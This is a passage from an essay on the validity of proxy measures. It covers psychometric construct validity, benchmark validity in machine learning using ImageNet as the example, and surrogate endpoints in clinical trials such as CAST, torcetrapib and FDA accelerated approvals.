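Their account is consistent with the premise that a validity claim reaches beyond the proxy, and it describes one kind of separate support, which is agreement among proxies with different flaws. Sweating, fraternity gossip and performance under shock are all poor proxies for anxiety, but in different ways. A method that tracked only the irrelevant part of one would not be expected to correlate with the others. The evidence is weaker when proxies share a flaw. If X is a questionnaire too, some of the 0.68 may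 come from a general willingness to admit to problems. Psychologists later made this comparison systematic with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough numbers on construct validity. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. At least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) therefore has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on an inventive laboratory puzzle, then perhaps at least 36 percent of that variance reflects creativity. That puts the share due to creativity between 36 and 84 percent. They acknowledged that the lower figure is less certain, because the test and the puzzle might overlap in something irrelevant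 to creativity. If both reward persistence, for instance, the true share could be well below 36 percent.

A bad criterion can be useful at first. Psychologists initially trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and they would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. People came to trust thermometers over the sense of touch in a similar way, though nobody had an independent way to know the temperature. In both cases, other evidence justified trusting the new measure over the old criterion, which agreement between the two could never have done.

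Psychology has few laws to build networks from. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that its theories were crude and half explicit, and Borsboom thinks this defeats their account. Suppose a network links intelligence to more general knowledge and less crime. Many other attributes, such as years of schooling, also fit that description, so the network can't pick out intelligence.

In practice, many researchers used the term "construct validity" without the theory it requires. Cronbach complained in 1980 that the typical validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations with miscellaneous other tests and demographic variables." Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that little has changed: few researchers follow the 1955 advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Correlations with other proxies are separate support only if someone has said beforehand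 what they should be if the test measures T and if it doesn't.

### Existence and causation

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity without a nomological network. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. The definition has no other conditions and does not refer to correlation.

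Borsboom distinguishes validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the work people do to find out whether the test has it. In the same way, whether a theory is true is separate from anyone's testing it. Agreement with a proxy belongs to validation, as does expert opinion, so it can be evidence that a test is valid but can't make the test valid. This position is stronger than the argument at the start of this section requires, because it implies that even a perfect correlation with the target wouldn't make a test valid. A measure of thunder, for example, is not a measure of lightning, however closely the two are correlated.

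Borsboom's example of height and weight is also awkward for this definition. Tall people tend to weigh more *because* they are tall. Height exists, and differences in height cause differences in bathroom scale readings, so the scale seems to meet both conditions for a valid measure of height. One could require height to act on the reading more directly, but that would be an extra condition, and it isn't easy to state.

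Medical spending raises the same problem with more at stake. Illness causes people to spend money on care, so spending counts as a valid measure of health need, even though it understated the needs of Black patients in the hospital study. Borsboom accepts such consequences. On this view, validity doesn't come in degrees and has no direct connection with bias. It concerns only whether a test measures the right attribute, and how well the test does so is a separate question for statisticians.

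That is consistent, and the definition does exclude some useless methods, such as "N alone" from the last section, because the target has no effect on N. But a method that measures 0.1T plus a great deal of N would still qualify as valid. An evaluator who has established that the target affects the scores still has to find out what else affects them, and how much.

### Validity as an argument

In a 2013 article, the measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of an interpretation or use of test scores, not of the test itself. The same scores can support one conclusion but not another, and more ambitious conclusions need more evidence. The American professional associations for education and psychology adopted much the same position in their 2014 testing standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the intended interpretations and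 uses of the scores.

Validation then means writing down the steps that lead from a score to a decision, with the assumptions behind each, and gathering evidence on whether those assumptions hold. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide for educators, explains Kane's version, which has four steps. In a driving test, for example, the examiner scores the candidate's driving, takes the score to show how the candidate would do on other test routes, takes that to show how the candidate will drive alone, and finally issues a licence. The third step, from the proxy (driving in a test) to the target (driving alone), is probably the weakest, because a candidate may drive very carefully with an examiner in the car.

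Kane also holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. In the dispute over Optum's software, the evidence supported reading the scores as forecasts of cost, but not using them to decide which patients were sick enough to need extra help. Both sides could cite good data because they were arguing about different conclusions.

The argument-based account fits the argument about proxies best, because it turns the demand for separate support into a general rule. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet that demand. A test publisher can list many assumptions and collect evidence only for the easy ones. The account also doesn't specify what is required for a test to *measure* something, as opposed to being good for some purpose. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) see a division of labour between two accounts, in which the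 causal account describes what validity is and the argument-based account describes how people can come to know about it.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some philosophers think that people ask too much of validity, and defend a *thin* conception on which a test is valid if it does what its users want in a particular setting. On a *validity-first* account, which builds on this conception, researchers first establish that various tests are useful, then develop theories of why they are, and conclude that intelligence or satisfaction exists only if those theories do well enough. The causal account reverses this order, because on that account a test can be a valid measure of satisfaction only if satisfaction exists.

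Suppose a company surveys its customers before changing its service, and the survey's developers promised that acting on the answers would raise profits. If profits rise, the survey was a success, even if nobody has shown that each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction that the survey detected. Most companies would not think they need a theory of satisfaction before calling the survey good.

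A more theoretical argument concerns the MCAT, the admission test for American medical schools. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard imagined applicants taking science courses instead of humanities to raise their scores, after which the scores no longer predicted who would do well in medical school. Anyone who thinks validity is a fixed relation between a test and a real attribute seems forced to say either that the relation changed because students picked different courses, or that the test was never valid even though it had worked for years. The thin conception avoids this problem, because on that view the test was useful in that setting and no longer is.

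Defenders of the thin view also point out that measurement sometimes settles what the target is. In nineteenth-century America, campaigners for married women's property rights argued that housework counted as a contribution of labour to the household. No instrument could have shown whether they were right, so people had to decide what to count, and most now regard the answer as obvious. Even a census requires decisions about how to count tourists, soldiers and people with two homes.

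Borsboom repeats an old joke against defining validity as usefulness, in which a well-known intelligence test is useful for hitting people because it comes in a big, heavy box. Defenders of the thin view can answer that they mean the usefulness of the scores. I think the other side can also answer the MCAT dilemma, because the relation between a score and a real attribute can change with circumstances. For example, a thermometer moved from the shade into direct sunlight stops tracking the air temperature, but this doesn't show that air temperature was never real.

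The thin view is right when people want only to forecast the criterion itself, which covers a large class of cases. A good record of prediction is then enough, because P and T are the same quantity. Cronbach and Meehl made this point about a test used to predict how much students' palms sweat.

This proviso matters because a company that can't wait for the profit figures, and checks its survey against repeat visits instead, is relying on a proxy again. Success in medical school is likewise only an immediate criterion for anyone who wants good doctors. Even a survey that forecasts profit may not show that better service would raise it, since loyal customers might both give high ratings and spend more whatever the service is like. A measure is useful for a particular purpose, and an evaluator who has measured something else still has to show how it relates to that purpose.

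### From ImageNet to image classification

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's approach to benchmarks in machine learning. A benchmark of this kind is a fixed prediction problem with a shared dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking of models. Their formula is that a measurement plus some assumptions implies a conclusion, and their method for examining the assumptions has four steps:

1. Define the conclusion that people want to draw from the scores.
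2. Specify the conditions under which it would follow.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and go round again if necessary.

Large conclusions usually depend on several smaller inferences, of which they describe five.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, come from random draws on one population, and are numerous enough |
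| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are varied, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant features |
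| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects what is useful, is fair across groups, and does no wider harm |

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to judge progress in computer vision. In its best-known contest, models had to sort images into 1,000 categories. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015, and many researchers took this as evidence that computers were getting better at classifying images in general. That conclusion depends on the first three inferences in the table.

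Generalization holds up fairly well, although researchers had reused the same test images for years and might have adapted their models to them. Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by building a new test set in the same way as the original. Models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on it, but their order stayed the same. Newer and more accurate models lost less, though one would expect them to lose more if adaptation were the cause. Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from subtle differences in how they had collected the images.

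A model's accuracy on ImageNet is a better guide to its rank on other image sets than to its accuracy there. When Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks, the ranking stayed almost the same. Later teams built image sets that differed more from ImageNet, and again found large drops in accuracy but stable rankings. Small corruptions of an image can also reduce accuracy sharply. So a model with a 4 percent error rate on ImageNet may have a far higher one elsewhere, though it will probably still outperform the same models.

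Conceptualization concerns what the contest leaves out or distorts. The organizers added 90 dog breeds to make it harder, so dogs are overrepresented for a test of general vision. Each photograph has one official label, although about 20 percent could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the contest let a model make five guesses and counted it correct if any of them matched. A model that labels a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" therefore gets full credit. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street. When experts supplied several labels for each image, the gaps between models shrank.

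Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but gives much weaker support to claims about how often a model will be wrong. This fits the earlier finding that errors in a proxy distort a ranking less when they affect every method alike. A ranking helps researchers choose between designs, but someone deciding whether a model is accurate enough to rely on needs the error rate itself. The other image sets are also proxies for image classification, so if they all favour the kind of photograph that people post online, agreement between them won't reveal that bias.

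Low scores need the same scrutiny. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict children's circumstances at age 15. All 160 submitted models did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. A larger sample or additional survey questions might have improved the forecasts, so concluding from these scores that life outcomes are unpredictable also requires the predictability inference.

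In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply validity theory to AI evaluation by starting with an existing score and asking which claims it can support. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that it will also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, which is a criterion anyone can check, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which is a claim about a construct. Both claims may be true, but the Olympiad score is much better evidence for the first. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a benchmark because it fails to measure reasoning, when it might support a narrower claim well.

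*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should follow the social sciences in separating debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, partly so that people without technical training can join the former. Salaudeen and colleagues count this among the work that focuses on designing good measurements and offers less to someone who has to use an existing benchmark. That seems fair, but a score can't support a claim about reasoning if the people arguing over it mean different things by the word. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist means open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it doesn't.

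## Surrogate endpoints: when the proxy stands in for a treatment's effect

A clinical trial evaluates a treatment, and the target is usually how long patients live or how well they feel and function. These outcomes can take years to observe, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. If the treatment improves the surrogate, they infer that it will help the patient.

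A good predictor of an outcome can be a bad measure of a treatment's effect on it. As Fleming and DeMets wrote in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Grey hair predicts death because old people have more of it, but dyeing it doesn't extend anyone's life. To judge a drug, researchers need a surrogate that transmits the drug's effect, so that they can predict the change in the outcome from the change in the surrogate.

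### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats. These beats start too early in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, and often cause no symptoms. Fleming and DeMets put the increase in the risk of cardiac death at almost fourfold. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients whose arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had yet tested whether they prevented deaths.

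The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987. According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 people. Wiki Journal Club's *CAST I* lists the entry requirements: a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, an average of at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and weakened pumping of the heart. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had started this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients were then randomised to a drug or a placebo, without knowing which they were taking.

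This design favoured the drugs, because it left out everyone whose surrogate had not responded. But in April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count included a few more patients.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
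| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor without a comparison group would have had trouble noticing this. Among 20 such patients, the doctor would expect one or two deaths with the drugs and one or none without them, and the patients' known heart damage could have explained any death. Non-fatal arrhythmias, fainting and heart failure gave no warning either, because they were about equally common in both groups. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Some came from shock after a new heart attack, which no one had been watching for.

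A second trial, CAST-II, continued testing moricizine and also stopped early. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it. For the long-term phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 with placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the long-term results showed no sign of a benefit to offset the early harm.

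### How a treatment can bypass its surrogate

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is a sign of the disease but plays no part in causing the outcome, so changing it does nothing for the patient.
- The disease harms patients through several causal pathways, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works through a pathway that the surrogate doesn't reflect, so a trial that measures only the surrogate misses a real benefit.
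- The treatment affects the patient in ways that have nothing to do with the disease, such as damage to another organ.

Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects of this last kind the most important. Researchers choose a surrogate for its connection to the disease, so they have little reason to expect it to reflect harm that arises elsewhere. But Fleming and DeMets admit they can only speculate about which pathway explains a particular failure, because even afterwards nobody fully understands what the drug did.

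Whether lowering cholesterol saves lives has depended on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis that combined the results of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total deaths by 1 percent. In a later Scandinavian trial, simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. Someone who saw only the cholesterol readings would have taken simvastatin for a stronger version of the older treatments and missed that it reduced total deaths, which the older treatments, taken together, did not.

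Torcetrapib looked even better by its surrogates. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease took the statin atorvastatin, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year, those on torcetrapib had 72 percent more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, than at the start and 25 percent less LDL, the "bad" kind. But their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 percent higher than that of patients on atorvastatin alone, and their death rate was 58 percent higher. The investigators stopped the trial early.

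Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which seemed to explain some of the deaths, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. The investigators also suspected a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or the mechanism by which the drug raised HDL. Nobody has established the cause, so we can't tell from the trial whether raising HDL is useless or whether another effect of the drug cancelled the benefit.

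### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year CAST reported its first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out the four conditions that researchers use to check this. If Z is the treatment, P the surrogate and T the true outcome, then:

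1. Z affects P.
2. Z affects T.
3. P is associated with T.
4. Among patients with the same value of P, T does not depend on Z.

The last condition, often called Prentice's criterion, matters most. In symbols it is f(T | P, Z) = f(T | P), where f is a probability distribution and the bar means "given". Once we know a patient's surrogate value, the treatment they received should give us no further information about the outcome. To test this, researchers fit a regression that predicts T from both P and Z, and check whether Z's contribution disappears.

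The fourth condition requires showing that the treatment has no effect beyond what the surrogate captures, and a small trial can miss an effect that is really there. Buyse and Molenberghs use a trial in which 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease, took either interferon or a placebo. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true outcome was losing at least three by one year. Interferon made both more common. Buyse and Molenberghs treat the fourth condition as satisfied. Yet among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 65 on placebo (14 percent) and 9 of 40 on interferon (23 percent) went on to lose three. The gap may be due to chance, but 190 patients are too few to show that the surrogate captured the whole effect.

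Freedman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. If a drug's effect on survival shrinks by 60 percent when researchers adjust for the surrogate, the proportion is 0.6. Freedman and colleagues would then require the lower end of the proportion's confidence interval to exceed a value such as 0.5 or 0.75. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that a surrogate can meet this requirement only when the treatment has a very large effect on the true outcome, which is rare.

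Prentice's criterion is also very strong, because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's side effects as well as its benefits. It applies to one treatment at a time, so showing that it holds for a drug requires measuring the true outcome in patients who took that drug. By then, the surrogate is no longer needed to judge the drug.

A surrogate can also meet all four conditions and still fail to satisfy the definition. In an artificial example from Buyse and Molenberghs, the surrogate has three levels, at which the chance of the true outcome is 20, 50 and 80 percent, whatever the treatment. Of 500 untreated patients, 50, 300 and 150 are at the three levels. Treatment changes these numbers to 150, 100 and 250. A test would easily detect the change in the surrogate, but 280 patients in each group have the outcome, because the treatment moves people out of the middle level in both directions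 and the effects cancel.

### A perfect correlate that gives the wrong answer

Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, show that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the outcome within each group of a trial and still mislead about the treatment's effect. A stronger correlation would therefore not be enough to prevent failures such as CAST.

Suppose higher values are worse for both the surrogate P and the outcome T. In the untreated group T = P, and in the treated group T = 2P, so the correlation in each group is 1. If treatment lowers the average of P from 10 to 8, the average of T rises from 10 to 16, so the surrogate improves while the outcome gets much worse. The range for r(M,T) given earlier doesn't exclude this, because it applies to correlations in a single population. If we pool the two groups, the correlation between P and T is below 1.

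Baker and Kramer's medical example is the adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Suppose every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, but only some adenomas are dangerous. A drug that prevents only the harmless ones could halve the number of adenomas without preventing any cancers. If it also made dangerous ones more common, cancers would rise. Two trials had recently found that aspirin reduced adenomas, and Baker and Kramer objected to concluding from this alone that it reduced bowel cancer. They saw a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, where men on the drug had fewer prostate cancers but a larger share of those cancers were high-grade. This doesn't establish that more of the men would die, but it makes the number of cancers a poor measure of the drug's effect on deaths.

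If Prentice's criterion were met, the lines for the two groups would coincide, and a lower P would always go with a lower T. Researchers could also get the right answer if they could predict both lines from earlier studies. Baker and Kramer think such prediction is rarely possible, because each new treatment is likely to produce a different line.

### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes, yet harms patients. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2007 in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which showed that surrogates meeting several formal definitions of validity could still produce the paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) summarises three ways the paradox can arise, which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described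 in 2013.

One possibility is that the treatment helps patients through its effect on the surrogate but harms them more in some other way, as torcetrapib may have done.

A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, where something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, patients in better general health may have better laboratory results and also live longer. A drug that improves the results without improving their health will not help them, so even a slight toxic effect leaves them worse off. Randomising treatment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable, but it doesn't remove this confounding, because patients' surrogate values aren't randomly assigned.

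The paradox can also arise because the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients while the surrogate matters most in others. Suppose that higher values are better, and that there are two kinds of patient:

| Patients | Change in surrogate | Effect on outcome of each unit of surrogate | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 40% | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.46 | −0.34 |

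The average change in the surrogate is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2. The average change in the outcome is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34. A researcher who multiplied the average change in the surrogate (0.2) by the surrogate's average effect on the outcome (0.46) would predict a benefit of about 0.09. The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and raising the surrogate would help every patient. The treatment still does harm on average because it lowers the surrogate in the patients who most need it raised.

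*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns VanderWeele's routes into three questions about a proposed surrogate: might the treatment have a direct harmful effect, might the association be due to confounding, and might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcomes the surrogate affects? Answering "probably not" to all three gives more reason to trust the surrogate. But the answers are matters of judgement, and the doctors who prescribed encainide might well have answered "probably not" each time.

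### Judging a surrogate by its record

Researchers can also look at how well a surrogate has predicted the effects of past treatments. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two kinds of evidence. The *individual-level association* is the correlation between surrogate and true outcome across patients. The *trial-level association* is the correlation, across trials, between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome.

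To measure the trial-level association, researchers gather randomised trials that recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome. They plot the treatment's effect on the true outcome against its effect on the surrogate, with one point per trial. They then fit a line and report R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the surrogate is no help in predicting the trials' results, to 1, where it predicts every result exactly.

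In breast cancer, the individual-level and trial-level associations diverge for one surrogate but are both strong for another. The first surrogate is pathological complete response, which means that no cancer is found at surgery after drug treatment. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had relapses and other bad events at less than half the rate of the rest. But the trial-level R² was 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the response rate barely predicted its effect on those events. The second surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. In 8 trials of treatment after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, its individual-level correlation with overall survival was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85, with one outlying trial excluded.

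Direct effects and confounding could both weaken the trial-level association for complete response, but Buyse and colleagues consider another explanation, that doctors see the surrogate and act on it, arguably the most important. If doctors give stronger treatment to patients whose cancer remains, those patients' survival may catch up, and a drug with a lower response rate may lead to the same survival as one with a higher rate. This can happen even when the surrogate lies on the causal pathway.

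The same process can weaken a good surrogate. In advanced bowel cancer, researchers tested progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies, as a surrogate for survival. The trial-level R² was 0.98 in an analysis of 10 trials from a time when patients had few options after their tumour grew, but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. More drugs had become available by then, so the time until the tumour grew had less influence on when the patient died.

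### How strong is strong enough?

There is no agreed threshold for validating a surrogate. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) uses R, the square root of R². According to *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017), IQWiG considers a surrogate's validity proven only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for R lies at or above 0.85. If the whole interval lies at or below 0.7, the surrogate has a proven lack of validity, and anything else is unclear. Other schemes use different thresholds, and *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024) calls the thresholds arbitrary.

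Under IQWiG's demanding rule, disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer would count as unclear, even though it is one of the best surrogates in cancer research. The confidence interval for R² runs from 0.67 to 1, so R could be as low as 0.82. The early bowel cancer analysis would have passed, with R at least 0.94, though the surrogate later performed much worse. A confidence interval accounts for the small number of trials behind it but not for changes in medical practice.

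The *surrogate threshold effect* is often more useful to someone planning a trial. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict, with reasonable confidence, some effect on the true outcome. An analysis from January 2026, *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, estimated it for men with a type of advanced prostate cancer. The effects are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which events happen in two groups, so a ratio of 0.5 means half the rate. Across 11 trials with 9,927 patients, the fitted line was

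log(HR for death) = −0.041 + 0.334 × log(HR for progression)

On this line, a drug that halved the rate of progression would cut the death rate by about 24 percent. The threshold was 0.85, so researchers should expect a survival benefit only from a drug that cuts the rate of progression by at least 15 percent. But R² was 0.61, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.87, so the size of the benefit would still be quite uncertain.

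Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, recommend reporting prediction intervals for this reason. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average across past trials, so it shrinks as trials are added. A prediction interval covers the likely result of one new trial, which is what the user of a surrogate nearly always wants to know. It therefore stays wide if trials really differ from each other.

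### Progression-free survival and accelerated approval

Progression-free survival is the most widely used stand-in for overall survival in cancer trials. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, found 91 studies that tried to validate it. In 47 of them, the researchers concluded it was a good surrogate. Only 24 of those 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 reported no figure that supported their conclusion. Results vary widely between cancers. Simon and colleagues give a trial-level R² of 0.56 for one common leukaemia but 0.15 for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of the lymph system.

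Follicular lymphoma also shows how one surrogate can be validated against another. Patients live so long that even progression takes years to observe, so researchers validated an earlier measure, the share of patients with no detectable cancer after 30 months. Its trial-level R² is high, at 0.88, but it predicts the effect on progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate. Even if both figures held in the same set of trials, the correlation between effects on the 30-month measure and effects on survival could be anything from 0.04 to 0.68, by the formula from the section on correlations.

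The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. The company is then supposed to confirm the benefit in further trials. The FDA can also grant traditional approval based on an established surrogate, in which case it requires no further trials of whether the drug works. Between 2009 and 2014, the FDA approved cancer drugs for 83 uses, 55 of them based on a surrogate. Kemp and Prasad report how much trial-level evidence supported those 55 decisions.

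| Trial-level correlation with survival | Accelerated approvals | Traditional approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No study existed | 21 | 15 |
| 0.7 or below | 4 | 8 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.85 or above | 0 | 3 |

One would expect weaker evidence in the first column, since accelerated approval exists for cases where the evidence is incomplete. The second column is harder to defend because half of the traditional approvals relied on a surrogate that nobody had validated at the trial level, with no obligation to validate it later.

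Kemp and Prasad also describe what happened to 36 cancer drugs approved on a surrogate, by either path. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 had improved survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. Of the 18 that failed, only one clearly improved quality of life. The best-known case is bevacizumab, which the FDA gave accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed progression by 5.9 months in one trial. Later trials found a smaller delay, no gain in survival and substantial side effects, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

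A drug may extend survival even when a trial fails to show it. Patients whose cancer grows usually switch to another treatment, which can hide a real difference, and in slow-growing cancers there may be too few deaths to compare. Simon and colleagues mention a leukaemia trial in which one drug combination was clearly better at delaying progression, but the difference in survival was still not statistically significant after six years. They add that a long remission on a tolerable treatment is itself valuable to patients. Still, when more than a third of the drugs have no survival result after four years, the confirmatory step isn't working. A 2022 US law lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug receives accelerated approval.

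Regulators continue to accept new surrogates. In April 2024, an FDA advisory panel voted unanimously to allow minimal residual disease as a basis for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The test looks for the few cancer cells that remain after treatment and can find one among 10,000 cells. Simon and colleagues say the panel had about as much data as exists for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, where the test predicts a treatment's effect on progression fairly well (R² of 0.78) and its effect on survival less well (0.5).

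Readers of a trial report can't weigh any of this unless they know the main outcome is a surrogate. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a survey of 626 randomised trials, of which 17 percent used a surrogate as the main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid. Two reporting standards published in 2024 address this, SPIRIT-Surrogate for trial protocols and CONSORT-Surrogate for finished trials. Researchers following them should state that an outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and cite the evidence for its validity.

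### The case for surrogates

The main argument for surrogate endpoints is that they save time. In the HER2-positive breast cancer trials, it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die. Researchers could therefore report in roughly half the time by using disease-free survival as the main outcome. If the drug works, patients who would have relapsed while waiting for the survival data can get it sooner. Insisting on survival data leads to deaths too, although nobody can identify the patients who died because of the wait.

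Surrogates also make trials smaller, because the surrogate event is usually more common than the true one. A trial of whether finasteride prevents deaths or symptoms from prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men, and counting cancers found by biopsy instead cut this to a third. Sometimes researchers can't measure the true outcome. European researchers who test yellow fever vaccines measure antibodies instead of counting infections, because the virus doesn't circulate in Europe.

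Some surrogates are well supported. Disease-free survival after surgery for colon cancer had a trial-level R² of 0.9 across 15 trials. Blood pressure has a different kind of support. In large trials, people who took drugs to lower it had fewer strokes and lived longer. Drugs that work in quite different ways have since shown the same benefit, which makes it less likely that some other property of one drug produced it. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets still worried that calcium channel blockers, a newer class of blood pressure drug, might cause heart attacks. Settling the question took later trials with heart attacks as an outcome, which did not bear out the concern.

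Kemp and Prasad doubt that surrogates save as much time as their defenders think. A company can use the faster outcome to finish sooner, or to test its drug in patients at an earlier stage of disease, where events take longer to occur but the market is larger. Kemp and Prasad compare two drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer. The trial of TDM-1 enrolled patients who had already had other treatment and measured survival, while the trial of pertuzumab enrolled newly diagnosed patients and measured progression. Both took about three and a half years. Two drugs can't establish a pattern, but they do show that a trial using a surrogate doesn't always finish sooner than one measuring survival. Kemp and Prasad would accept a surrogate if trials had validated it, or if the disease is rare and deadly with few treatments. In either case, they would want a trial of survival or quality of life to have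 finished enrolling patients first.

### Combining several surrogates

Economists have the same difficulty when they want to know whether a job-training program raises earnings ten years later. Their *surrogate index* combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome. They first fit a model that predicts later earnings from, say, first-year employment, wages and hours, using records of other people for whom they have all of these. They then apply the model to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for people who had the training with the average for people who did not. If the averages are $31,000 and $30,000, the estimated effect is $1,000.

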